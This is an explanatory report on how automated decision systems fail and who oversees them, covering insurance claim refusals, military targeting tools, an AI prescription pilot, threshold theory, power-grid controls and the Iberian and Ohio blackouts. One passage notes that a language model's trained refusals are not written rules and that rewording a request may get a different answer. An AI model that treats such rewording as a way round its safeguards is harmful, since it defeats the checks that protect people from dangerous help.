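# Automated decisions in power grids, finance, medicine and war: how they fail and who oversees them

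## Kinds of automated decision and kinds of harm

An automated decision system is software that turns data into an action or a recommendation without a person working out each case. Such systems hold the frequency and voltage of power grids within limits, flag payments that may be criminal, halt trading on stock exchanges, read medical images and propose targets to armies. Some act within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to step in. Others produce a list, and a doctor, a bank employee or an officer decides what to do with it.

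Governments often draw the boundary more narrowly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion makes sense for benefit claims, but on a power grid it would leave out protection relays, which disconnect equipment when a measurement leaves its set range. A relay uses no judgment, but a wrong setting can black out a city, so an account of harm has to include systems that only apply fixed rules.

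### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The oldest kind of system applies rules that people wrote in advance. The American health insurer Cigna built one called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records of the system. Cigna staff listed the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness. When a claim includes a test or treatment that is not on the list for the patient's illness, the software marks the claim for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal.

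Developers train a learned model on many examples instead of giving it such a list. The examples might be images in which people have labelled the vehicles, and a training program adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, uses models of this kind. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how these models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target.

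Maven also contains a general-purpose language model, which is trained on a broad range of text and code and takes instructions in ordinary language. During the 2026 war in Iran, this model was Anthropic's Claude. A former chief technology officer of the programme said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns across thousands of the vision models' detections.

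The three kinds differ in how people find their mistakes. An auditor can read Cigna's list line by line and find the wrong entry. A vision model has no such list to check, so testers estimate its error rate from sample images, which may not resemble images from the next war. A language model accepts anything a user can type, so testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

### Advisory, supervised and unsupervised systems

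How much a mistake matters depends partly on whether a person can prevent its effect. An advisory system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. A supervised system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An unsupervised system, such as a protection relay or fraud software that freezes a bank account on its own, acts without a person able to step in first. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* (Morris, Maddalon and Miner) reserves the term "autonomy" for unsupervised AI systems.

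A product can move between the levels without any change to its software. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot, announced by Utah in January 2026, in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Doctronic's technology as based on a large language model. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, which makes the system advisory. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review the decisions afterwards, when they can learn from an error but may be too late to prevent it. Pharmacists see that an AI produced the renewal and may refer it to a doctor, so the second phase is supervised as long as the pharmacist checks the renewal.

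In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At the same rates, 1,000 further requests would leave the pharmacist to catch about 65 renewals that a reviewing doctor would have disputed. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

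### When nobody has time to check

Formally, PXDX is advisory, because a doctor signs every refusal. According to Cigna's records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim, too little time to open a patient's file. Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

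The same dispute surrounds Lavender, an Israeli military tool that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known militants. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) relays anonymous intelligence officers' account that the list reached 37,000 people at one point and that officers spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer put it at 20 seconds, The Conversation reports. Examining every name for an hour would have taken 37,000 hours, or about a year's work for eighteen people. The IDF, Israel's military, replied that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that the tool is "simply a database". The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) also argues, because a directive can require an examination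 that officers have no time to carry out.

Some regulators now classify a system by what its users do with it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved. The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the outcome, and must consider the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks and having designed the software do not count. California's rule, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds would fail both tests, whatever law governs the insurer. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations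 apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently in practice.

Speed alone does not prove that checking has lapsed. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, but many people may have been checking targets in parallel. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Knowing how many minutes of human attention each target received would settle the question, but the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance when Al-Monitor (2026) asked. Lack of time is also only part of the problem, because reviewers with plenty of time still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

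### Limits, and four ways they fail

If human review can be this thin, much depends on the limits inside the system. A limit is a rule that the system must not break, and it can take several forms. The simplest is a numeric range. For example, a relay compares voltage or frequency with a set minimum and maximum many times a second and disconnects the equipment when the reading falls outside that range. A list names what the system may or may not act on, such as Utah's 192 drugs, or the hospitals and schools that a targeting program must exclude. A threshold is the score above which a system acts or raises an alert. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that officers using Lavender chose the score above which they could mark a person as a target.

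Language models add another kind of automated decision, the trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as for help with a nerve agent, until it usually declines them. The rule isn't written in the code, so nobody can look it up, and rewording a request may get a different answer. Developers also set limits by contract, which bind the customer but don't change the software. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

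An automated system can cause harm because its limit is wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna's software worked exactly as its designers intended, and Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, though only a test could have produced one. Seven months after the blood was drawn, an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary.

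A correct limit can also fail because it relies on stale data. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck a school in a building that had earlier been a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor. This suggests an outdated record, but it does not establish how the building came to be a target. A rule against striking schools does not protect a school that the database still lists as a barracks. Human Rights Watch found a similar weakness in data that the Israeli military had published online, apparently by mistake. The data's population figures for Gaza matched a ten-year-old census. Any cap on expected civilian deaths depends on how many people the planners think live in an area.

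People sometimes override a limit that is sound and current. According to officers whose account Meyer relays, Israel used to reserve assassination for senior operatives whom analysts had thoroughly assessed, but dropped that restriction after the attacks of 7 October 2023. The IDF says it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality. An override can be open and include safeguards. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) explains, and Utah openly waived those requirements for its pilot under a contract with safety conditions. An override is a failure when the harm the limit guarded against then happens.

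In other cases, the software did not contain the limit at all. Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds, but nothing in PXDX made the doctor open the file. Each of these failures needs a different repair. Fresher data would not have helped van Terheyden, and a stricter rule about schools would not have corrected an old map.

### Where to set the threshold

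The threshold has the most developed theory of any kind of limit. A system that raises alerts can produce a false alarm, which is an alert or action when nothing is wrong, or a miss, which is a real case it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so someone has to decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other.

Let p be the probability, given the data, that a case is real. Let C_false be the harm from a false alarm and C_miss the harm from a miss. We assume for now that correct decisions cause no harm.

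| | The case is real | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | 0 | C_false |
| The system does not act | C_miss | 0 |

If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and therefore

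p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The weight of each error is then its cost minus the cost of the correct decision in the same case.

Suppose that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With C_false = 1 and C_miss = 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the system should act whenever the chance of a real case exceeds 1%. At a probability of 2%, the expected loss is 0.98 from acting and 1.98 from waiting. At 0.5%, it is 0.995 from acting and 0.495 from waiting. When the probability is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 actions are false alarms, even though the system is doing what its owners asked.

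The rule applies only if p is a real probability, and many systems produce only a score. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common family of models, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With such a model, the developer has to find the right cut-off by experiment.

The probability also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real. Suppose an invented screening program catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 cases with a base rate of 0.1%, it flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 4,995 of the others, so an alert is correct about 1.8% of the time. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that is enough to justify acting. If the base rate is halved, the program flags 45 real cases and about 4,998 others, and an alert is correct 0.9% of the time. Under the same rule, the alert should now be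 ignored, even though the software and the judgment of how bad each error is have not changed. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that base rates and the severity of errors affect the problem only through a single combined ratio, so halving the base rate has the same effect as halving how bad a miss is. A threshold that suited one population can therefore be badly wrong for another with a different base rate.

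### The cost ratio as a moral judgement

The formula takes costs as given, so it doesn't justify the figure of 99. Elkan points out that these costs need not be money and can include the severity of an illness. The formula can also be used in reverse, since a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. That makes a miss 99 times as bad at a threshold of 1%, equally bad at 50%, and a ninth as bad at 90%. Anyone who sets a threshold on a probability has therefore taken a position on how the two harms compare, including a developer who leaves it at the usual default of 50%.

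The right threshold depends on what the system does after an alert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the standard examples: missing a cancer is far worse than alarming a healthy patient, and letting a bomb onto a flight is far worse than searching an innocent passenger. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, observe that a false alarm in medicine can still lead to unnecessary treatment or harmful further tests. If the action is an air strike, a false alarm kills someone who should have been safe. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold near 1%.

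It also matters whose costs are counted. Elkan gives a credit card example from the bank's side. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, while the threshold for a $100 payment is 15.5%. The $20 cost of refusing a legitimate payment represents the customer's annoyance. A customer stranded abroad without a working card might put that cost higher, which would raise the threshold.

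Cigna made a similar calculation in 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. In a presentation, it estimated 17,800 more refusals a year and savings of about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. It listed "a negative customer experience" and possible extra costs for patients as drawbacks, but added the test. The officers in Meyer's account described a trade-off in lives, saying that the IDF accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF denies carrying out strikes whose expected civilian harm is excessive.

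The person harmed by a false alarm is rarely the one the alert protects, so adding up the harms also hides a choice about who bears them. Menon and Alexander argue that designers must explicitly justify moving risk from some people to others, even when the total risk falls. The people who end up with the risk usually haven't agreed to it.

### Five measures of harm

A single figure for harm is useful for setting a threshold but too crude for comparing a blackout with a wrongful air strike. Five measures allow a better comparison: how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can reverse it, how much time there is to intervene, and whether the victims can find out and appeal.

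Canada's rules use several of these measures. The directive sorts systems into four levels, from decisions with effects that are "reversible and brief" to those that are "irreversible and perpetual", and a human must make the final decision at the upper two levels. Departments find a system's level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which awards up to 169 points for risk. Questions about data can contribute 55 points and questions about impact only 52, so a low score on data can offset a high score on impact. Keeping the five measures separate avoids this problem. Departments that do not know an answer are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option, which counts an unknown harm as a small one, whereas leaving the answer blank would show that the harm is unknown.

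The measures affect one another. The harm from a PXDX refusal is mild, usually a bill for a few hundred dollars, and a successful appeal reverses it. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If that estimate held for the 300,000 refusals of early 2022, about 285,000 went unchallenged, and a reversible harm became permanent in nearly every case. Patients did at least receive a letter, although it omitted how little time the doctor had spent. Civilians in a war may not even know that such a system is in use, as Menon and Alexander note, and no appeal can reverse a death. A customer whose bank account is frozen finds out when a payment is first declined, and the damage that follows depends on how quickly a person at the bank can lift the freeze.

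## How power grids balance themselves automatically

A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so at every moment generators and batteries must supply the power customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. Customers switch devices on and power plants fail without warning, and automatic controls correct the resulting imbalances. Most of these controls work on principles much older than AI.

### What frequency and voltage measure

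Grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and is normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. All the conventional generators on a grid turn in step, so NERC, the body that sets North American grid standards, compares each grid to "a single large machine" whose speed is the frequency (*Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document*, 2021). The generators slow down when customers draw more power than the turbines supply and speed up when they draw less.

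Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so a city can have dangerously low voltage while the frequency is normal. Low voltage makes motors overheat or stall, and high voltage damages insulation.

### Inertia in the first seconds

When a large power plant fails, the first response comes from inertia. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, define it as the energy stored in large rotating generators and some industrial motors. As the rotors slow down, that energy flows to customers and covers the shortfall for a few seconds, without any device having to detect the failure.

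The speed of the fall depends on the size of the loss and the amount of stored energy. Let E be the kinetic energy of all the rotors, f the frequency and ΔP the missing power. The rotors lose energy at the rate ΔP. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1% loss of speed corresponds to a loss of about 2% of the energy. This gives

rate of fall = ΔP × f / (2 × E).

Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 200 GW-seconds of energy in its spinning rotors and loses 2 GW of generation, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Frequency falls at 2 × 50 / (2 × 200) = 0.25 Hz per second. Without any response, it reaches 49.0 Hz in four seconds. By then the rotors have released only 8 GW-seconds, or 4% of their stored energy, but the grid's equipment tolerates only a narrow range of frequencies. With half the stored energy, the same loss would take the grid to 49.0 Hz in two seconds.

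Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that do not inherently provide inertia. Replacing conventional plants with these sources therefore makes frequency fall faster after a failure. But inverters can also respond faster than steam valves, in fractions of a second according to NLR's *Understanding Inertia Without the Spin*. *Inertia in the NEM explained*, from Australia's grid operator AEMO, treats inertia as one option among several, since a faster or larger response can make up for less inertia. Texas has a relatively small grid and a lot of wind power, so it faced this problem early. Its operator allowed noncritical customers to respond quickly to changes in frequency, which helped the state run on 58% wind power at one point in 2019.

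### Governors

A governor adjusts a generator's power when its speed changes. Denholm and colleagues describe the traditional design, in which weights spin on the generator's shaft. If the shaft slows, the weights move inward and shift a lever, which opens a valve to let more steam into the turbine. Modern governors do this electronically. Demand also helps balance the grid a little, because many motors use less power when the frequency drops.

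Engineers call the strength of a governor's response its droop. With a droop of 5%, a common setting, a 5% fall in frequency (2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid) would move a generator through its whole range of output. Suppose the grid in the example has 40 GW of generators with this setting and enough spare capacity. Replacing the lost 2 GW takes 5% of their capacity, which they supply once frequency has fallen by 5% of 2.5 Hz, or 0.125 Hz. Frequency settles at about 49.88 Hz, after dipping lower while the valves open.

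Governors can't bring the grid's frequency back to 50 Hz by themselves. They provide extra power only while frequency is low, so they withdraw it as frequency recovers. A controller has to change the generators' targets to restore the frequency fully.

### Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control is software in a control centre that sends new output targets to selected generators every few seconds. It restores frequency over several minutes. On most large grids, several organisations each balance supply and demand in their own area, so the software also has to work out which area caused a shortfall. It does this by calculating the area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

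ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10 × B × (F_A − F_S) − I_ME

- NI_A is the net actual interchange, meaning the power flowing out of the area to its neighbours minus the power flowing in.
- NI_S is the net scheduled interchange, the flow that the area has agreed to.
- B is the frequency bias setting, which represents how much the area's output should change when frequency changes. It is a negative number because output should rise when frequency falls.
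- F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency.
- I_ME corrects for known errors in the meters.

The US federal rule *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard* gives the usual unit of B as megawatts per 0.1 Hz, so the formula multiplies B by 10. In the grid covering western North America, NERC (2013) adds a term to correct clocks that have drifted because frequency ran high or low. Texas and Quebec are each a single area, so they only need to control frequency.

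An invented example shows why the formula includes a bias term. South loses a 1,000 MW plant, and frequency on its 60 Hz grid settles at 59.96 Hz. In neighbouring North, which has a bias of −50, governors have raised output by 20 MW, and the extra power flows to South. North's ACE is 20 − 10 × (−50) × (−0.04) = 20 − 20 = 0, so its software doesn't change the generators' output and the extra power keeps flowing. Without the bias term, North's ACE would be +20 MW, and its software would cut output while South still needed the power.

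South has a bias of −100. Its governors supply 40 MW and it imports the other 960 MW, so its ACE is −960 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.04) = −1,000 MW. This matches the output of the plant it lost, and its software raises generation until the ACE returns to zero.

An area with a negative area control error (ACE) is generating too little power, which helps lower the grid's frequency when it is too high. NERC's standard *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* accounts for this by multiplying each area's ACE by the frequency error at the time and averaging the results over 12 months.

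### Dispatch by operators

Over minutes and hours, operators decide which plants to run, how much reserve to keep and whether to buy power from neighbours. Software does much of this work too, searching for the cheapest mix of plants that will not overload any line. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators in the United States work in about 140 main and backup transmission control centres.

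ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that wrong inputs to its dispatch software caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market. ERCOT's rule-based checks could leave some problems undetected for more than six months. Operators have time to correct a bad dispatch instruction if they notice it.

### Voltage and reactive power

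Voltage needs separate controls. Motors and transformers work by means of magnetic fields. They draw energy from the grid to build up each field and return it a fraction of a cycle later. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power. It delivers no net energy, but it takes up capacity on the lines and lowers the voltage along them. The drop along a line is roughly

(R × P + X × Q) / V,

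where P is ordinary power, Q is reactive power, V is the voltage, R is the line's resistance and X is its reactance, the opposition that comes from its magnetic field. On high-voltage lines X is several times larger than R, so a megawatt's worth of reactive power lowers the voltage much more than a megawatt of ordinary power. Grids therefore try to produce reactive power close to where customers need it.

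An automatic regulator on each large generator measures the voltage and adjusts the current in the rotor, which changes how much reactive power the machine supplies. It responds within a fraction of a second. Capacitors also supply reactive power, but their output varies with the square of the voltage, so they supply less when the voltage falls and the grid needs more. At 90% of normal voltage, a capacitor supplies only 81% of its normal output.

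Some transformers adjust themselves in steps to keep customers' voltage steady. If the transmission grid is short of reactive power, these adjustments can pull its voltage down further, because restoring customers' voltage also restores their demand. Even when every transformer follows its settings, together they can push a region towards voltage collapse.

### Protection relays and load shedding

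The distance relay, a common type of protection relay, detects short circuits by dividing the voltage on a line by the current. A line at 200,000 volts carrying 1,000 amperes gives a ratio of 200 ohms. If a tree causes a short circuit nearby, the voltage might fall to 40,000 volts and the current rise to 4,000 amperes, giving 10 ohms. A relay with a threshold of 30 ohms would then signal a circuit breaker to open. The whole process usually takes about a tenth of a second.

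Low voltage and heavy current on an overloaded grid also reduce the ratio of voltage to current that the relay measures. The relay may then disconnect a healthy line, a false alarm that shifts the line's power to neighbouring lines that may already be near their limits. Making the relay less sensitive raises the risk of a miss, in which a real short circuit continues. Engineers also stagger the delays on neighbouring relays so that the one nearest a fault acts first, which means a setting that suits one line can be wrong for the surrounding grid.

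Load shedding is the last defence if frequency keeps falling. Relays at substations disconnect blocks of customers until demand matches the remaining supply. In most of the United States this starts at 59.5 Hz, and in Texas at 59.3 Hz, according to Denholm and colleagues. In continental Europe it starts at 49.0 Hz. If the grid in the worked example were serving 40 GW of demand, disconnecting 5% of that demand would make up for the lost 2 GW.

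Engineers choose in advance which blocks of customers to disconnect, and usually try to spare hospitals and other essential services. These choices can become outdated. A neighbourhood that used to consume power at noon may now export it from rooftop solar panels, so disconnecting it would worsen the shortage.

### Decisions that leave no time for a person

No operator could notice the fall, identify the cause, choose 2 GW of customers and disconnect them in the four seconds available in the worked example. The typical times below show which controls have to work without human approval.

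| Control | Typical time | Can a person step in first? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and breaker clearing a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | No |
| Generator voltage regulator | A fraction of a second | No |
| Load shedding, once frequency crosses the threshold | A fraction of a second | No |
| Governor | Starts within seconds | No |
| Automatic generation control | New targets every few seconds, full effect in minutes | Yes, operators can suspend it |
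| Dispatch | Minutes to hours | Yes |

The first four controls are unsupervised, and automatic generation control is supervised. People use their judgement on the unsupervised controls months or years earlier, when they choose the settings. Checking those settings improves safety more than adding another person to the control room.

### Machine learning in use

Grid companies use machine-learning models mainly for forecasting and planning. As of August 2025, ERCOT was using two such tools to predict how much energy Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. Each tool averages the results of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. The tools update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead. ERCOT was still developing another tool to find the bad dispatch data described above.

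*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that American utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and a lack of audit trails are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Investigators need that kind of record after a blackout.

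PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, uses a Google tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants. Among other things, the tool checks whether applicants have proved that they control their site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

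These tools only advise operators, but a forecast that overstates the energy in the batteries may lead them to keep too little other reserve for the evening. They would usually have hours to notice the error, whereas a wrong relay setting takes effect at once.

### Language models in the control room

Control-room assistants based on language models are mostly at the research or demonstration stage. The case for them is that a disturbance can produce more alarms than anyone can read. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

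EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, offers a free demonstration of an alarm assistant called aLLarMa (EPRI, 2026). An operator types a question, such as which alarms concern voltage, and receives a table of results with an explanation from a language model. The online version covers a single substation. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions. EPRI claims that the tool's safeguards "eliminate hallucinations" (invented answers), partly by keeping operational data separate from the model. That separation could stop the model from making up a reading, but the model could still misunderstand the question or explain a correct table badly.

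eGridGPT is a research project at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. It combines language models with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which the software can test a recommendation. Its alarm tool, SEA-IT, groups alarms and proposes responses. In Kroposki's example, the tool reports that frequencies are falling and asks the operator to answer yes or no to changing the generators' automatic control. That makes it an advisory system, although only a single keystroke separates its advice from an action on the grid.

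Choi (2026) reports in *Control Room of the Future* that by June 2026 SEA-IT was running on local computers with funding from the US Department of Energy. Choi lists several obstacles to wider use. Security rules keep control-room software off cloud services, confidentiality agreements prevent developers from getting the data they need for training, and a model may face an extreme event unlike anything in its training data. The last problem is the most serious, because operators most need help in emergencies.

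Other work is at an earlier stage. ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024) reports that grid operators in several countries are still scoping research on AI for decision support. In the United States, Brookhaven Lab is leading a $14 million project on large general-purpose models for the grid. Vendors are more confident. GE Vernova's *AI at the Helm* lists reduced outages among the benefits of AI, but the company sells grid software, so its marketing is weak evidence that outages have fallen.

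None of these learned models or language models opens a breaker or sets a generator's output by itself. ERCOT lists recommending load shedding in an emergency only as a potential use for language models, and warns that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. Kroposki goes further and envisions a future control room with "automation especially in emergency condition". Operators would then have the least time to check the software's most important decisions.

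AI could also affect equipment through the settings of older controls. EPRI is experimenting with an assistant called Raphson, which runs grid studies using a group of AI agents. EPRI's list of tasks for a protection agent includes checking how relays work together and updating their settings. Raphson works with simulation software, and an engineer approves the plan and reviews the results. If the engineer missed a mistake in a new setting and someone loaded it into a real relay, the relay could disconnect a healthy line in a tenth of a second.

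## Blackouts involving automatic controls, and the rules that followed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The two countries had been using about 31,500 MW, and more than 50 million people live there. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find the causes. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Relays meant to protect individual power plants disconnected so many plants that the whole grid failed.

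### Half an hour of rising voltage

The trouble started with oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth across a grid. A power converter in southern Spain drove the first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large regions of the European grid swung against each other. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, cutting Spain's exports and switching in more lines within Spain, and the oscillations died down.

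Both steps also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is switched on and uses it up when it carries a heavy load, so a grid with many lightly loaded lines has too much. Operators can absorb the excess with shunt reactors, large coils connected to the grid. They had disconnected some when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to decide on each reactor and switch it by hand, which took longer than the time left before the blackout.

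Wind and solar plants made the problem worse because of how Spanish rules told them to operate. Most absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write the relation as

Q = P × tan(arccos(pf)),

where P and Q are again ordinary and reactive power and pf is the power factor, P / √(P² + Q²). At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They therefore absorbed about 100 megavars less (the megavar is the reactive counterpart of the megawatt), just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

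Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* summarise the panel's reports and describe the sequence of events that followed.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnect or cut output | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A relay disconnects a transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
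| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | Relays open the lines to Morocco, then the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

Many rooftop solar systems probably shut down as well. Nobody could measure this directly, but the power that local networks drew from the main grid rose by about 317 MW in the first minute.

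Automatic load shedding worked as designed but didn't save the grid. It reacts to low frequency, while the main problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers can push voltage up further by reducing the load on the lines. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia, the lack of which some commentators blamed for the blackout.

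Engineers tried to restart several Spanish regions from local power plants, but many attempts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Phone systems at distribution companies and power plants also broke down. Portugal's grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00, but the last Spanish customers didn't get power back until later that morning.

### Relays that protected each plant and brought down the grid

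The plant near Granada was absorbing 165 megavars when its overvoltage relay tripped. Losing that absorption raised the voltage at other plants, which tripped their relays and removed still more absorption from the grid. This could have happened even if every relay had worked perfectly, because no relay's operation depends on how it will affect nearby plants.

Many of the relays were also set wrongly. Some had thresholds below the voltage that their plants were legally required to withstand. Others disconnected the plant without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Some measured voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, at points where it could be higher. The relay near Granada measured the 220 kV side of a transformer, while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, below the usual European maximum of 420 kV. According to Digital Substation, an industry publication, at least ten disconnections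 broke the applicable requirements.

Even correct relay settings would have left very little margin between the grid's permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An older plant could therefore legally disconnect at about 435 kV, while the grid was still within its legal limit. The limit in the rules was wrong, so inspecting individual relays would not have revealed the problem.

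The grid operator relied on conventional power plants to control voltage, but several large ones delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules set no financial penalty for this. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

That morning, Spain's grid had passed its standard security check, which tests whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component. Such checks cover voltages on transmission lines but not the relays inside plants. Albustami and Taha propose a method that calculates the voltage at each relay after a disturbance and predicts which relays will act next. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every disturbance that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. An operator would need accurate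 relay settings from plant owners to use it. If a plant's data is missing, the method marks the plant as one that can't be confirmed safe, so the operator knows which owners to ask.

### Ohio, 2003: the alarms stopped and nobody knew

Operators in Ohio had much longer to act on 14 August 2003, but they didn't know anything was wrong. The blackout that started there affected about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

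The alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stalled shortly after 14:14, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for that failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings, but staff relied on alarms to identify which of the thousands of readings mattered. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no record of the disconnection.

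At 14:41 the main server failed. The system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems because they share a component. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59 seconds to refresh.

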